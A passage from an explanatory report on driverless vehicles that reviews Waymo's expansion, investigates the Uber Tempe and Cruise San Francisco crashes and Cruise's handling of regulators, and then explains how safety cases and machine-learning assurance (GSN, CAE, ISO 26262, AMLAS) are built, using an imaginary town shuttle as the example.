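Regulation explains less of the delay, at least in the United States. Waymo was legally running cars with empty front seats in 2018, long before it had a large service. In 2019 Musk predicted that the technology would satisfy Tesla by the second quarter of 2020, and that the company would then need to satisfy regulators. Yet in 2025 Tesla still kept an employee in the front seat when it carried paying customers in Austin, where it was allowed to operate, so the technology had still not met Tesla's own standard.

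Rules affect which places get a service first. Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that the company could simply show up in some cities but would need more preparation for Washington, D.C. (Observer's *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana on What's Next* (2025)). The effect may be larger for companies that want to sell one design in many countries. A United Nations forum did not adopt the first global regulations for fully automated driving until June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

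### Waymo's expansion

Driverless taxis did eventually work, despite the missed dates. Waymo was operating in five US cities at the start of 2026 and had promised five more that year. It had reached 14 by September, when it opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and 15 by November.

Brooks was too pessimistic on one important point. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose where to be picked up and dropped off before 2032. He now accepts that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like one, eight years early, although he still objects to its remote helpers and to where the cars sometimes drop him.

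Waymo has found it easier to add cities than rides. Mawakana said in October 2025 that the company would reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026, but late in 2026 it was providing a little over half that many. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, a record for the state. Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Waymo had also planned to begin driverless rides in London in 2026, but had not done so by October.

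Waymo reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. If it succeeds, it will reach the fleet size in Jaguar's 2018 announcement about five years late. Uber is aiming for 2,000 robotaxis by the end of 2027, according to InsideEVs' *Uber Wants Thousands Of Robotaxis By 2027. Waymo Is Already There*. It eventually wants 120,000 but has not said when.

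## What part did crashes play in the end of the Uber and Cruise programmes?

A test car from ATG, Uber's self-driving unit, hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A driverless Cruise car hit and seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Uber kept ATG for 33 months after its crash, and GM, Cruise's owner, funded Cruise for 14 months after the San Francisco crash. How far the crashes explain the end of the two programmes depends on what went wrong in each car and in the company behind it, and on how much trust the company lost.

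### Tempe

The Uber car was a Volvo XC90 with an experimental ADS. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the system made a mistake. Shortly before 10 p.m., the car was travelling at about 45 mph on a dry, lit road when a woman pushing a bicycle began to cross where there was no crosswalk. KPBS (2019) identified her as Elaine Herzberg, aged 49. The sequence below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents.

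| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Stationary and moving along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
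| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; withholds braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was doing 39 mph, and braked only after it.

The software detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly predicted her path. It estimated an object's movement from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions every time it changed the object's classification. Without that history, it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted a little longer, the software assigned her a typical goal for that type of object, which for a vehicle or bicycle was to continue along its lane. Even classifying her correctly as a pedestrian might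 not have been enough, because ATG had not included crossing the road away from a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

ATG's emergency rules delayed braking in the last second before the crash. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They had the software wait one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), in case the danger proved false or the operator stepped in. The software gave her no warning during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the crash altogether, and otherwise it would slow down gently.

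Hard braking is worthwhile even when a crash is certain, because a slower impact does less damage. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the wait began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared over that distance would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph. This is a best case, since brakes take time to build up force and ATG also limited how quickly that force could build.

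The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which ATG had switched off during automated driving because its radar used the same frequencies as ATG's and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and had an interest in the result, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reached a similar conclusion on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

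### The operator and the missing safety plan

The operator was the last safeguard, and she was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash, and it named her distraction as the probable cause. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced, as a contributing factor.

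ATG's own failings contributed too. People are poor at watching for failures in a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse at it as the machine improves. ATG made the job harder in autumn 2017, when it cut the crew of each test car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, including Cruise, used two. ATG had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018.

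ATG had no safety division or formal safety plan, and its head of operations handled safety alongside other duties. Yet its staff already knew about the hazard that killed Herzberg, so ATG did not need more driving to discover it. ATG used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they met such people on the road. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

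A safety case for these tests would have needed a claim such as "if the software does not respond to a person in the road, the operator will brake in time". To support it, ATG would have had to measure how often its operators looked away, and its own recordings would have counted against the claim. A reviewer would also have asked how much warning operators got, and would have learned that the software gave none while it withheld braking.

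Arizona had not asked for a safety case. It did not require companies to apply for permission to test a car with a person inside, and the NTSB listed the state's weak oversight as a contributing factor in the crash. Uber stopped testing everywhere the day after the crash, and a week later the governor suspended its right to test in Arizona. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

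### San Francisco

The Cruise car was empty, and another driver hit the pedestrian first. Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise dealt with regulators after the crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined what the car had done. Cruise filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services (Cruise, 2024).

A woman was crossing 5th Street in the evening against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one, where a Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and then drove off. The collision threw her back into the Cruise car's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. The Cruise software sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before the impact, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

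Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by starting to brake the moment she landed. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since people usually need more than a second to react. Cruise called the collision unavoidable, a slightly stronger claim than Exponent's that it "may not have been avoidable". Braking sooner could have made the impact less severe. The software predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that suggested they might collide, but it did not take this into account when planning the car's own movement.

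An attentive human driver would have behaved very differently after the impact. Cruise had designed different responses for different kinds of collision, so the software first had to determine which side of the car had hit the woman. It relied on her last tracked position, when the lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore registered a side collision. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but after this kind of side collision the car was supposed to pull over out of traffic.

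The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on with the woman underneath. It was already in the outermost lane, but a labelling error in its map led the software to reject the spot as a place to stop. The car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. It finally stopped the car because it detected one rear wheel turning differently from the others and treated this as a malfunction.

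The fault was in the design of the car's response. Exponent found no failed hardware or software fault that could have contributed. Pulling over makes sense after a scrape with another car, since a stationary vehicle can cause a second crash, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car. A safety case would have had to state that condition as a claim, such as "before it moves after a collision, the car establishes that nobody is beneath it". Cruise could have tested the claim with a dummy lying low in front of the bumper. Its road record would not have helped, because this was its first injury to a pedestrian in more than five million miles.

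### What Cruise told the regulators

More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging before the company briefed any officials on 3 October. An engineer had posted the news in the company's emergency chat channel at 3:45 a.m., and the dragging appears in notes from a preparatory meeting as "the biggest issue". Cruise met the mayor's office at 10:05, the federal vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), at 10:30, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) at 11:30. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions about it. The internet connection kept failing, so the officials probably never saw the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

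That afternoon Cruise showed the same video to the city's transport, police and fire officials without any trouble. The officials watched it as many as six times, and one asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Two of the Cruise employees present had not seen the video before.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an obsession with the press, and said that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. Early news stories had blamed the Cruise car without mentioning the Nissan, and executives had spent the night trying to correct them. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours, which is hard to reconcile with an intention to hide the dragging. But the DMV did not get a copy for ten days, and Cruise left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. Two senior employees may have been relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

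The law firm interviewed no regulators, and the companies it was judging were its clients. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, adds that the firm wrote nothing about GM's internal discussions. The firm's conclusion now looks too generous, because in November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation.

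Luu, an engineer who posted a copy of the report online, thinks the behaviour it condemns is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most. If he is right, Cruise behaved like an ordinary software company in a business that could not operate without its regulators' trust.

Cruise could have examined the fault in its organisation as readily as the one in the car. A safety case that covered the whole service could have included the claim that "after an injury, the company finds out what the car did and promptly tells its regulators", and a rehearsal would have tested it. Cruise had a written procedure for serious incidents, but at least one employee said that staff abandoned it that night because it took too much manual work. More than 200 people joined the online emergency room, and nobody took charge of what the company would tell officials. The full video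 was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not notify anyone until 6:28.

### Suspension, recall and penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the crash. It accused Cruise of failing to disclose the car's second movement, which the department had learned about from another agency. The Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permit, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident* (2024). Cruise could still test in California with a driver at the wheel, but within days it halted driverless service in every city. In early November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles to install a corrected version that would have kept the car still after the collision.

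Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and chief executive, resigned later that month. In December Cruise cut its workforce by 24%, and by January 2024 eleven employees with some involvement in the briefings had left. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had by then opened their own investigations.

The fines were small. Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to NHTSA over its incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 in the criminal case. The total of about $2.1 million equalled about nine hours of GM's spending on Cruise, which was running at $2 billion a year.

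### How much the crashes explain

Delay harmed both companies far more than any penalty did. ATG did not return to public roads until December 2018, nine months after the crash. When the NTSB completed its report in November 2019, ATG was still restricting itself to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, with two people in each car. Before the crash it had tested in five cities at up to 45 mph. A developer that finds faults by encountering new situations would have found few on that loop.

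ATG corrected the faults in its software fairly quickly. In its own simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Changing the organisation was slower. In May 2019 ATG expected to need four to five years to set up a full safety management system, a set of company-wide processes for finding and controlling risk. Uber sold the unit about nineteen months later.

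The crash therefore delayed ATG's product and made the unit harder to defend when the pandemic made Uber look for savings. But the crash did not end the unit by itself, since Uber had tolerated the delay until then.

The link between the crash and the end of the programme is closer at Cruise than at Uber. Uber's cars had always carried an operator, so ATG could resume its work by adding a second one. Cruise was selling driverless rides, so it lost its product when it lost permission to offer them. At GM's rate of spending, every month of the pause cost about $170 million.

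GM nevertheless meant to bring the service back. It put another $850 million into Cruise in June 2024, and in August Cruise agreed to offer its cars through Uber's app from 2025. GM would hardly have let Cruise sign that agreement if it had already decided to close the business. It must have decided later, when the cost of expanding and the strength of the competition were clearer than before the crash.

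Cruise's pause might have been shorter if the company had disclosed the dragging on the first morning. The DMV could still have suspended the permit, because a car that drives on with a person underneath is dangerous even if the company reports it honestly. But Cruise had a fix ready within about a month, and the DMV would have had less reason to doubt the fix if it had trusted the company.

Even returning to the road early would not have made expansion cheaper. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in 2022 over similar costs, although Argo had not had a crash like Uber's or Cruise's.

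## How is a safety case built?

A developer has to find the claims that would expose a system's faults before anyone gets hurt, which is harder than writing them for ATG and Cruise now that investigators have explained both crashes. The usual method is to describe the system, identify its hazards, set safety requirements, and then state claims and the evidence for them. The example here is an imaginary driverless shuttle that carries up to ten seated passengers round a small town at no more than 25 mph. Its figures are illustrative unless credited to a source.

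The shuttle's developer should start the safety case along with the design. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues observe in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2026) that many carmakers leave it until the end. They warn that a team which gathers its evidence first tends to build the argument around whatever it has. An early draft is also easier to act on. If it shows that the shuttle's sensors don't cover the road just in front of the bumper, the developer can still move a sensor.

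### From the town route to a list of hazards

The shuttle runs on a 2.5-mile loop with eight marked crossings and no traffic lights, which the developer has mapped. Its operational design domain (ODD) covers daylight, dry or wet roads and speeds up to 25 mph, and excludes snow, ice and heavy rain. The description also includes the depot, chargers and remote staff.

Every exclusion from the ODD means the shuttle has to detect when conditions no longer qualify. Loba and colleagues construct a small argument about this for driverless trucks. They start from a template containing the claims that the truck measures the weather correctly and identifies heavy snow as outside its ODD. They then add a claim that the truck stops safely in response, because otherwise a truck could satisfy the whole argument and keep driving through the snow.

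The next step is to list the hazards, and Waymo's three categories can help. Favarò and colleagues call a hazard architectural if it comes from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, and their examples are badly secured cargo and an intruder in the vehicle. For the shuttle, the list might include the blind spot in front of the bumper, approaching a crossing too fast, and a depot worker forgetting to clean the sensors. The categories overlap, and Waymo uses them partly to divide the work between teams.

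One hazard can have several kinds of cause. The shuttle might fail to stop for someone on a crossing because its brake controller has broken down, or because low sun has dazzled the cameras. Engineers need different methods to find these two causes.

### Rating the hazards

A hazard leads to harm only if somebody is exposed to it and nobody brings it under control. ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions, therefore has engineers rate each dangerous event on three scales:

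- Severity runs from S1, for light injuries, to S3, for life-threatening or fatal ones.
- Exposure runs from E1, for very rare situations, to E4, for everyday ones.
- Controllability runs from C1, where the people involved can easily avoid the harm, to C3, where they mostly can't.

If the shuttle's brakes fail as it nears a crossing, it could kill someone (S3). It passes crossings all day (E4), and nobody on board can stop it (C3). The three numbers add up to ten, which means D, the highest automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Nine means C, eight B and seven A, while anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. A fault that made the shuttle brake sharply for no reason might bruise its seated passengers (S1), so with the same exposure and controllability it would be ASIL B. The level determines how rigorously engineers develop and test the parts concerned.

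Controllability is hard to rate when a vehicle has no driver. ISO 26262 defines it by whether the people involved can react in time to avoid harm, and a pedestrian may not manage to jump back. Favarò and colleagues note that the industry has not yet agreed whether to count the vehicle's own ability to avoid harm. The shuttle's developer cautiously counts neither the pedestrian's reaction nor the vehicle's ability.

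ASILs don't apply to the dazzled cameras, because nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448 covers such cases and calls for an acceptance criterion and a measurable target that would show the shuttle meets it. The developer could use the limits that Krook and colleagues set for collisions with pedestrians. It would also need to know how often somebody steps onto a crossing so late that the shuttle has to brake hard. The table below assumes one such "hard encounter" every 100 hours, the rate Krook and colleagues assume for city streets at 30 km/h.

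| Impact speed | At most one impact in | Largest share of hard encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 km/h | 100,000 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10 to 20 km/h | 1 million hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 10 million hours | 1 in 100,000 |
| 30 to 40 km/h | 100 million hours | 1 in 1 million |
| Over 40 km/h | 1 billion hours | 1 in 10 million |

The shuttle's top speed of 25 mph is just over 40 km/h, so a collision without any braking would fall under the strictest limit. If the shuttle slows to 15 mph (24 km/h) before every crossing, the worst impact falls in the middle row, and the developer has to show a rate of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10 million. Slowing down adds less than half a minute to each loop.

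Krook and colleagues describe an earlier method that sets a car's speed in the same way. On a 70 km/h city road, a pedestrian gets in the car's way once in 10,000 hours. If the car drives at 60 km/h, 5% of those encounters end in an impact at 10 to 20 km/h, or one such impact every 200,000 hours. That is five times the allowed rate, so the car has to drive more slowly.

### From safety requirements to test results

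The developer now writes requirements that engineers can build to and test. The shuttle must detect anyone on or beside a crossing from at least 20 metres away. It must approach at no more than 15 mph and start braking within half a second of somebody stepping out. The brakes must slow it at a rate of at least 5 metres per second squared on wet asphalt with every seat full.

A shuttle that meets these requirements can stop from 15 mph in about 1.8 seconds, taking half a second to react and 1.3 seconds to brake. Suppose a parked van hides people until they are 3 metres from the shuttle's path. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second takes two seconds to cover that distance, so the shuttle stops before they reach its path.

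The top claim of the safety case is that the shuttle poses no unreasonable risk on its town route. Beneath it, each hazard has a branch of its own. The branch for crossings looks like this:

- **Claim:** the shuttle does not strike pedestrians at crossings. Since no vehicle can promise that absolutely, the claim means that at most 1 in 100,000 hard encounters ends in an impact at 20 to 30 km/h.
- **Argument:** a shuttle that meets its requirements stops in time, so an impact happens only if it fails to see the person, to decide correctly or to brake. The three failure rates together must not exceed 10 in a million.
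  - **Sub-claim 1:** it detects the person too late in at most 7 encounters in a million.
    - **Evidence:** recordings of 500,000 approaches to crossings with people nearby, with no late detections.
  - **Sub-claim 2:** it makes the wrong decision in at most 1 in a million.
    - **Evidence:** a mathematical proof that the rules for speed and braking prevent an impact, and tests that the software follows those rules.
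  - **Sub-claim 3:** its brakes fall short in at most 2 in a million.
    - **Evidence:** an analysis of how the two separate brake circuits could fail, and 200 test stops on wet asphalt, all of which met the requirement.

Krook and colleagues divide the permitted failures between sensing, planning and braking in the same way, and admit that they chose the shares arbitrarily. Adding the rates is cautious, because the chance that at least one part fails cannot exceed the sum. It is also cautious to count every failure as an impact in the middle row, since some would cause a slower impact or none. Slower impacts have looser limits, which the developer would check separately.

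Each piece of evidence supports a narrower claim than a hurried reader might assume. By a standard statistical rule, 500,000 approaches without a failure give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 6 in a million. The rule assumes that the approaches are independent, but many of the same people use the same crossings every day, so the real confidence is lower. The 200 stops are too few to establish a rate of 2 in a million. They show that the brakes are strong enough when they work, and the failure analysis has to show that they rarely fail.

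Recordings have a practical advantage over tests of the whole vehicle because the developer can collect them before the rest of the shuttle is ready and replay them through each new version of the detection software. It is harder to determine whether good results on recordings justify trust in a trained network.

The developer must also show that its staff ran the tests properly. Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) separates product evidence, such as test results, from process evidence, such as an internal audit confirming that staff followed the test procedure. The shuttle's 200 stops would need both kinds of evidence, because the results are of little use if nobody recorded how wet the asphalt was.

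### Trees, tables and prose

Engineers often draw such a branch as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Rectangles hold claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms hold strategies, the reasoning that splits a goal into smaller ones, and circles hold evidence, which GSN calls solutions. Solid arrows lead from each goal to whatever supports it, and hollow arrows lead to assumptions and context, such as the ODD. The arrows may not form a loop, so a goal can't support itself. A diamond beneath a goal means it still lacks support.

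Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) covers the same ground with three main elements. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for a British defence research agency, restrict each step of the argument to one of five kinds:

- Concretion makes a claim more precise, as when "does not strike pedestrians" becomes 1 in 100,000.
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts, such as seeing, deciding and braking.
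- Calculation or proof derives one claim from others, for example by adding three failure rates.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent, such as a test shuttle for the ones that will carry passengers.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim directly to a test result or document.

Each step also needs a side claim to justify it. For the decomposition, the side claim is that failures in seeing, deciding and braking cover every way the shuttle could hit someone at a crossing. A reviewer might object that a stopped shuttle could pull away while a child is bending down to pick up a glove in the blind spot in front of the bumper. None of the three sub-claims covers this, so the developer adds a fourth, that the shuttle confirms nobody is in front of it before it moves off. In GSN the new goal would carry a diamond until the developer had moved a sensor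 and tested the result. GSN users can record similar justifications at marked points in the tree, but the CAE templates make them a routine part of every step.

Trees show clearly what depends on what. If the developer changes the brakes, an engineer can follow the arrows upwards to find every claim that needs rechecking. But trees quickly become unwieldy. Krook and colleagues' tree developed only one line of argument about pedestrians, and they still needed to post an enlarged copy online.

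Waymo uses tables written in plain language, which it considers easier for its staff to use and maintain. Each row gives an argument and a link to its evidence. In the next column, the author lists the limitations and a counter-argument, and in the last, an alternative approach and Waymo's reasons for rejecting it. Favarò and colleagues added these two columns to counter confirmation bias, which critics say the neat structure of a GSN tree encourages. The limitations column in the shuttle's table would include the fact that the same commuters appear in the recordings day after day.

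Prose is better for explaining why a criterion is reasonable, because the explanation needs more than the few words that fit in a diagram's box. Bloomfield and colleagues insist on a written narrative alongside their diagrams. A sensible developer would use a tree for the outline, tables for the details and prose wherever a reader might ask why.

### Two defeaters

Once the branch looks complete, the developer should look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt some part of the case. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater weakens the grounds for believing a claim but leaves open whether it is true. A team can look for defeaters by checking for untreated hazards, personal bias and thin test coverage, or by writing a counter-case in which it tries to prove the opposite. Bloomfield and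 colleagues also held two workshops where outside experts looked for defeaters in the group's templates.

The calculation for the parked van assumed that people walk, but children sometimes run. A child running at 3 metres per second covers the 3 metres in one second. By then the shuttle has been braking for only half a second and is still doing about 9 mph. This rebuts the claim that a shuttle which meets its requirements always stops in time. The proof in sub-claim 2 was valid, but its assumption about walking speed was wrong for this town.

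The developer responds by requiring the shuttle to slow to 5 mph unless it can see at least 6 metres of clear ground on both sides of its path. From 5 mph, it stops in just under a second, before the running child arrives. With 6 metres of clear ground, the child needs two seconds to reach the path, which gives the shuttle time to stop from 15 mph. The town could remove the parking spaces next to the crossings, which would let the shuttle keep to its timetable.

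**The count of late detections relied on the software being tested.** Staff took the people the shuttle's software had detected in the recordings and checked when it had detected each one. The count therefore left out anyone the software had missed entirely. This defeater undercuts the evidence for sub-claim 1. The sub-claim might still be true, but 500,000 approaches without a late detection no longer support it.

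The developer has also filmed the crossings with fixed cameras. It runs a separate program on that footage to count pedestrians, and staff review every approach where its count differs from the shuttle's. They find one man, crouching to tie his shoelace, whom the shuttle did not detect until it was too close. Engineers correct the software, and the new version detects him when they replay the recording. This proves little, because they used the same recording to make the correction.

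The cautious choice is to keep counting the man as a failure. With one failure in 500,000 approaches, the developer can show only that the failure rate is below about 9.5 in a million, and the limit is 7. To show that the rate is below the limit, it needs about 680,000 approaches in total, with no further failures. If its test shuttles record 1,000 a day, it has to pay safety drivers for another six months. A developer short of money will be tempted not to look for cases like the man with the shoelace.

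### Assumptions that can expire

Both answers rely on assumptions about the town that may stop being true as the town changes. The developer should record each assumption along with an observation that would show it had failed.

| Assumption | What would invalidate it |
|---|---|
| A hard encounter happens about once in 100 hours | The shuttles record them more often |
| Nobody enters a crossing faster than 3 metres per second | Cameras record faster people, such as scooter riders |
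| The map shows every crossing | Roadworks bring a temporary one |
| People who step out suddenly are as easy to detect as others | Late detections are more common in hard encounters |

The last assumption is the weakest, because most of the recordings show people behaving normally. The first is easy to check and directly affects the permitted share of impacts. If hard encounters turn out to happen every 50 hours, that share halves to 1 in 200,000, and the existing recordings are no longer enough.

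UL 4600 calls measurements of this kind safety performance indicators. For the truck that must avoid heavy snow, Loba and colleagues suggest tracking how often it fails to detect the snow. If the figure crosses its threshold, the developer investigates. It may find that the threshold was wrong, or it may have to narrow the ODD or change the sensors and then rewrite the argument. If the general template lacked a claim, as Loba and colleagues' did, the developer should add it to the template too, so that the next project doesn't omit it.

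### What the standards contribute

Four general standards bear on the shuttle's case. The editions below are the ones that Loba and colleagues cite in 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Use for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Harm from electrical and electronic malfunctions | Rating a brake failure and analysing its causes |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm without a malfunction, including foreseeable misuse | Finding conditions such as low sun, and setting acceptance criteria |
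| UL 4600 (2023) | What the safety case as a whole must cover | Checking for omissions, such as charging, towing and maintenance |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Design, verification and validation of automated driving systems | Linking design and testing to the safety case |

ISO/TS 5083 is the newest of these documents and the most specific to driverless vehicles. It is a technical specification, a type of document that ISO publishes while a subject is still developing. A draft that Favarò and colleagues quote called for explicit acceptance criteria "for each known source of harm" in the intended use and ODD. ISO also published ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in 2024.

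Developers must still write the argument themselves, whichever of these standards they use. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) points out that UL 4600 gives criteria for judging a finished safety case but no procedure for constructing one. The industry also hasn't agreed which standards a developer of driverless vehicles should follow, and the paper recommends that the safety case explain why the developer chose the ones it did. A collection of certificates would not include that explanation.

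### Three published designs

Aurora, Waymo and a research group led from the Technical University of Braunschweig have each published a design for a safety case. None of them has published a complete case with its evidence, so outsiders can compare the designs but can't check whether the claims are true.

Aurora works down from a single claim, that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five claims support it: the vehicle is proficient in normal operation, it is fail-safe when something breaks, it is resilient against misuse and unavoidable events, the company resolves the safety problems it finds, and the company is trustworthy. The shuttle's crossing branch would be split in this tree, with late detection under "proficient" and brake failure under "fail-safe", so anyone interested in pedestrians would have to read both.

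Aurora uses the tree as a template and writes a separate case for each type of vehicle and ODD. For example, the claim that only qualified operators can get the vehicle's keys applies only when there are operators on board. Aurora has published the top four levels of the tree, without the supporting evidence. It says the full tree has hundreds of claims and thousands of pieces of evidence.

Waymo began with the tests it was already running. For each one, its safety case claims that the test has a suitable acceptance criterion, and supports this with two sub-claims, that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. This approach keeps the case close to what engineers do, but the available evidence may shape the argument, a bias that Loba and colleagues warn about.

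Waymo's protection against that bias is a map of what its tests on driving behaviour need to cover. The map has five dimensions:

- how severe the harm could be
- whether the Waymo car or another road user starts the conflict
- whether the test concerns obeying traffic rules, avoiding conflicts or avoiding collisions
- whether the driving system is working fully or has a fault
- whether the criterion judges single events or overall rates

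One of Waymo's tests compares how well its system and a computer model of an attentive driver avoid collisions. The map shows that this test covers only conflicts that other road users start, and only a fully working system, so Waymo needs other evidence for conflicts that its own cars start. The map would show a similar gap in the shuttle's recordings if they all came from vehicles with clean, working sensors. However, it cannot show a dimension that Waymo left out.

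The specialists who write Waymo's case did not develop the tests. The people responsible for the tests check the text for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias, but all of them work inside the company. Favarò and colleagues publish the method, the blank table and an outline for the collision test, but withhold the completed case, most of the numerical targets and the internal evidence.

The Braunschweig group worked with the truck maker MAN and the German testing company TÜV SÜD. In their 2025 paper, Loba and colleagues first drew up ten requirements for any safety argument for an automated vehicle, based on earlier research and their own experience. The resulting structure has separate arguments for the vehicle and for the organisation that develops it. It also separates compliance with the law, which is compulsory, from conformance to standards, which is usually voluntary, so a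 regulator could go straight to the part on the law.

Two further parts are meant for outside readers. One explains the system, its ODD and the company's vocabulary, which insiders tend to take for granted. The other, the soundness argument, describes how the company looked for weaknesses in its own case. The shuttle's developer would report the running child and the uncounted man there. Loba and colleagues explain their reasons for each part more fully than Aurora does, but they have not published the detailed GSN model behind the structure, which they developed in a German research project on driverless trucks.

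## How can a learned component be argued safe?

The claim that the shuttle detects people in time depends on a trained network, which engineers can't check by reading its code. The developer has to argue instead from the requirements it set, the data it used, the tests it ran, and what the rest of the vehicle does when the network is wrong.

### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for arguing that a learned component is safe. The method has six stages, each with a template argument. It is intended mainly for components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.

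| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The component meets the safety requirements that the wider system places on it | Descriptions of the system, the component and their surroundings | The system's own requirements are wrong; AMLAS assumes they are right |
| Safety requirements | Measurable targets for the model capture those requirements | Expert review, or simulation of a system that meets the targets | A target counts all errors equally, though misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than misreading it as 30 |
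| Data | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate enough | A log of how staff collected and labelled them, and checks on coverage | Rare combinations of conditions are missing |
| Training | The developer chose and trained the model appropriately | A development log, and tests on data kept out of training | The model has learned quirks of its training data |
| Verification | The model meets each target on data its developers have never seen | Independent tests or mathematical proof | The new data closely resemble the old |
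| Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the system and in use | Tests of the whole system, and monitoring in service | Conditions change, or the simulator differs from the road |

Even for a simple task, collecting data that covers every combination of conditions is hard. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system that recognises 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. A developer is unlikely to have pictures of all 16,856 combinations. To follow AMLAS, the developer has to identify the combinations with no pictures and explain why those gaps don't matter.

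Verification data need to come from a separate team that looks for realistic ways to make the model fail and hides its examples from the developers. Otherwise the developers could train the model to handle those examples without correcting the wider weakness. The shuttle's developer had this problem when it replayed the recording of the man tying his shoelace.

### SMIRK, a published example

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues applied all six stages to SMIRK, an emergency braking system, and published its software, data and safety case. SMIRK runs only in a simulator and assists a driver who remains in charge. When its radar detects an object that the car is on course to hit within four seconds, a network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" then checks the result. Its main part is a second network that compresses and then reconstructs the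 image. A poor reconstruction suggests the image is unlike the training data, in which case SMIRK doesn't brake.

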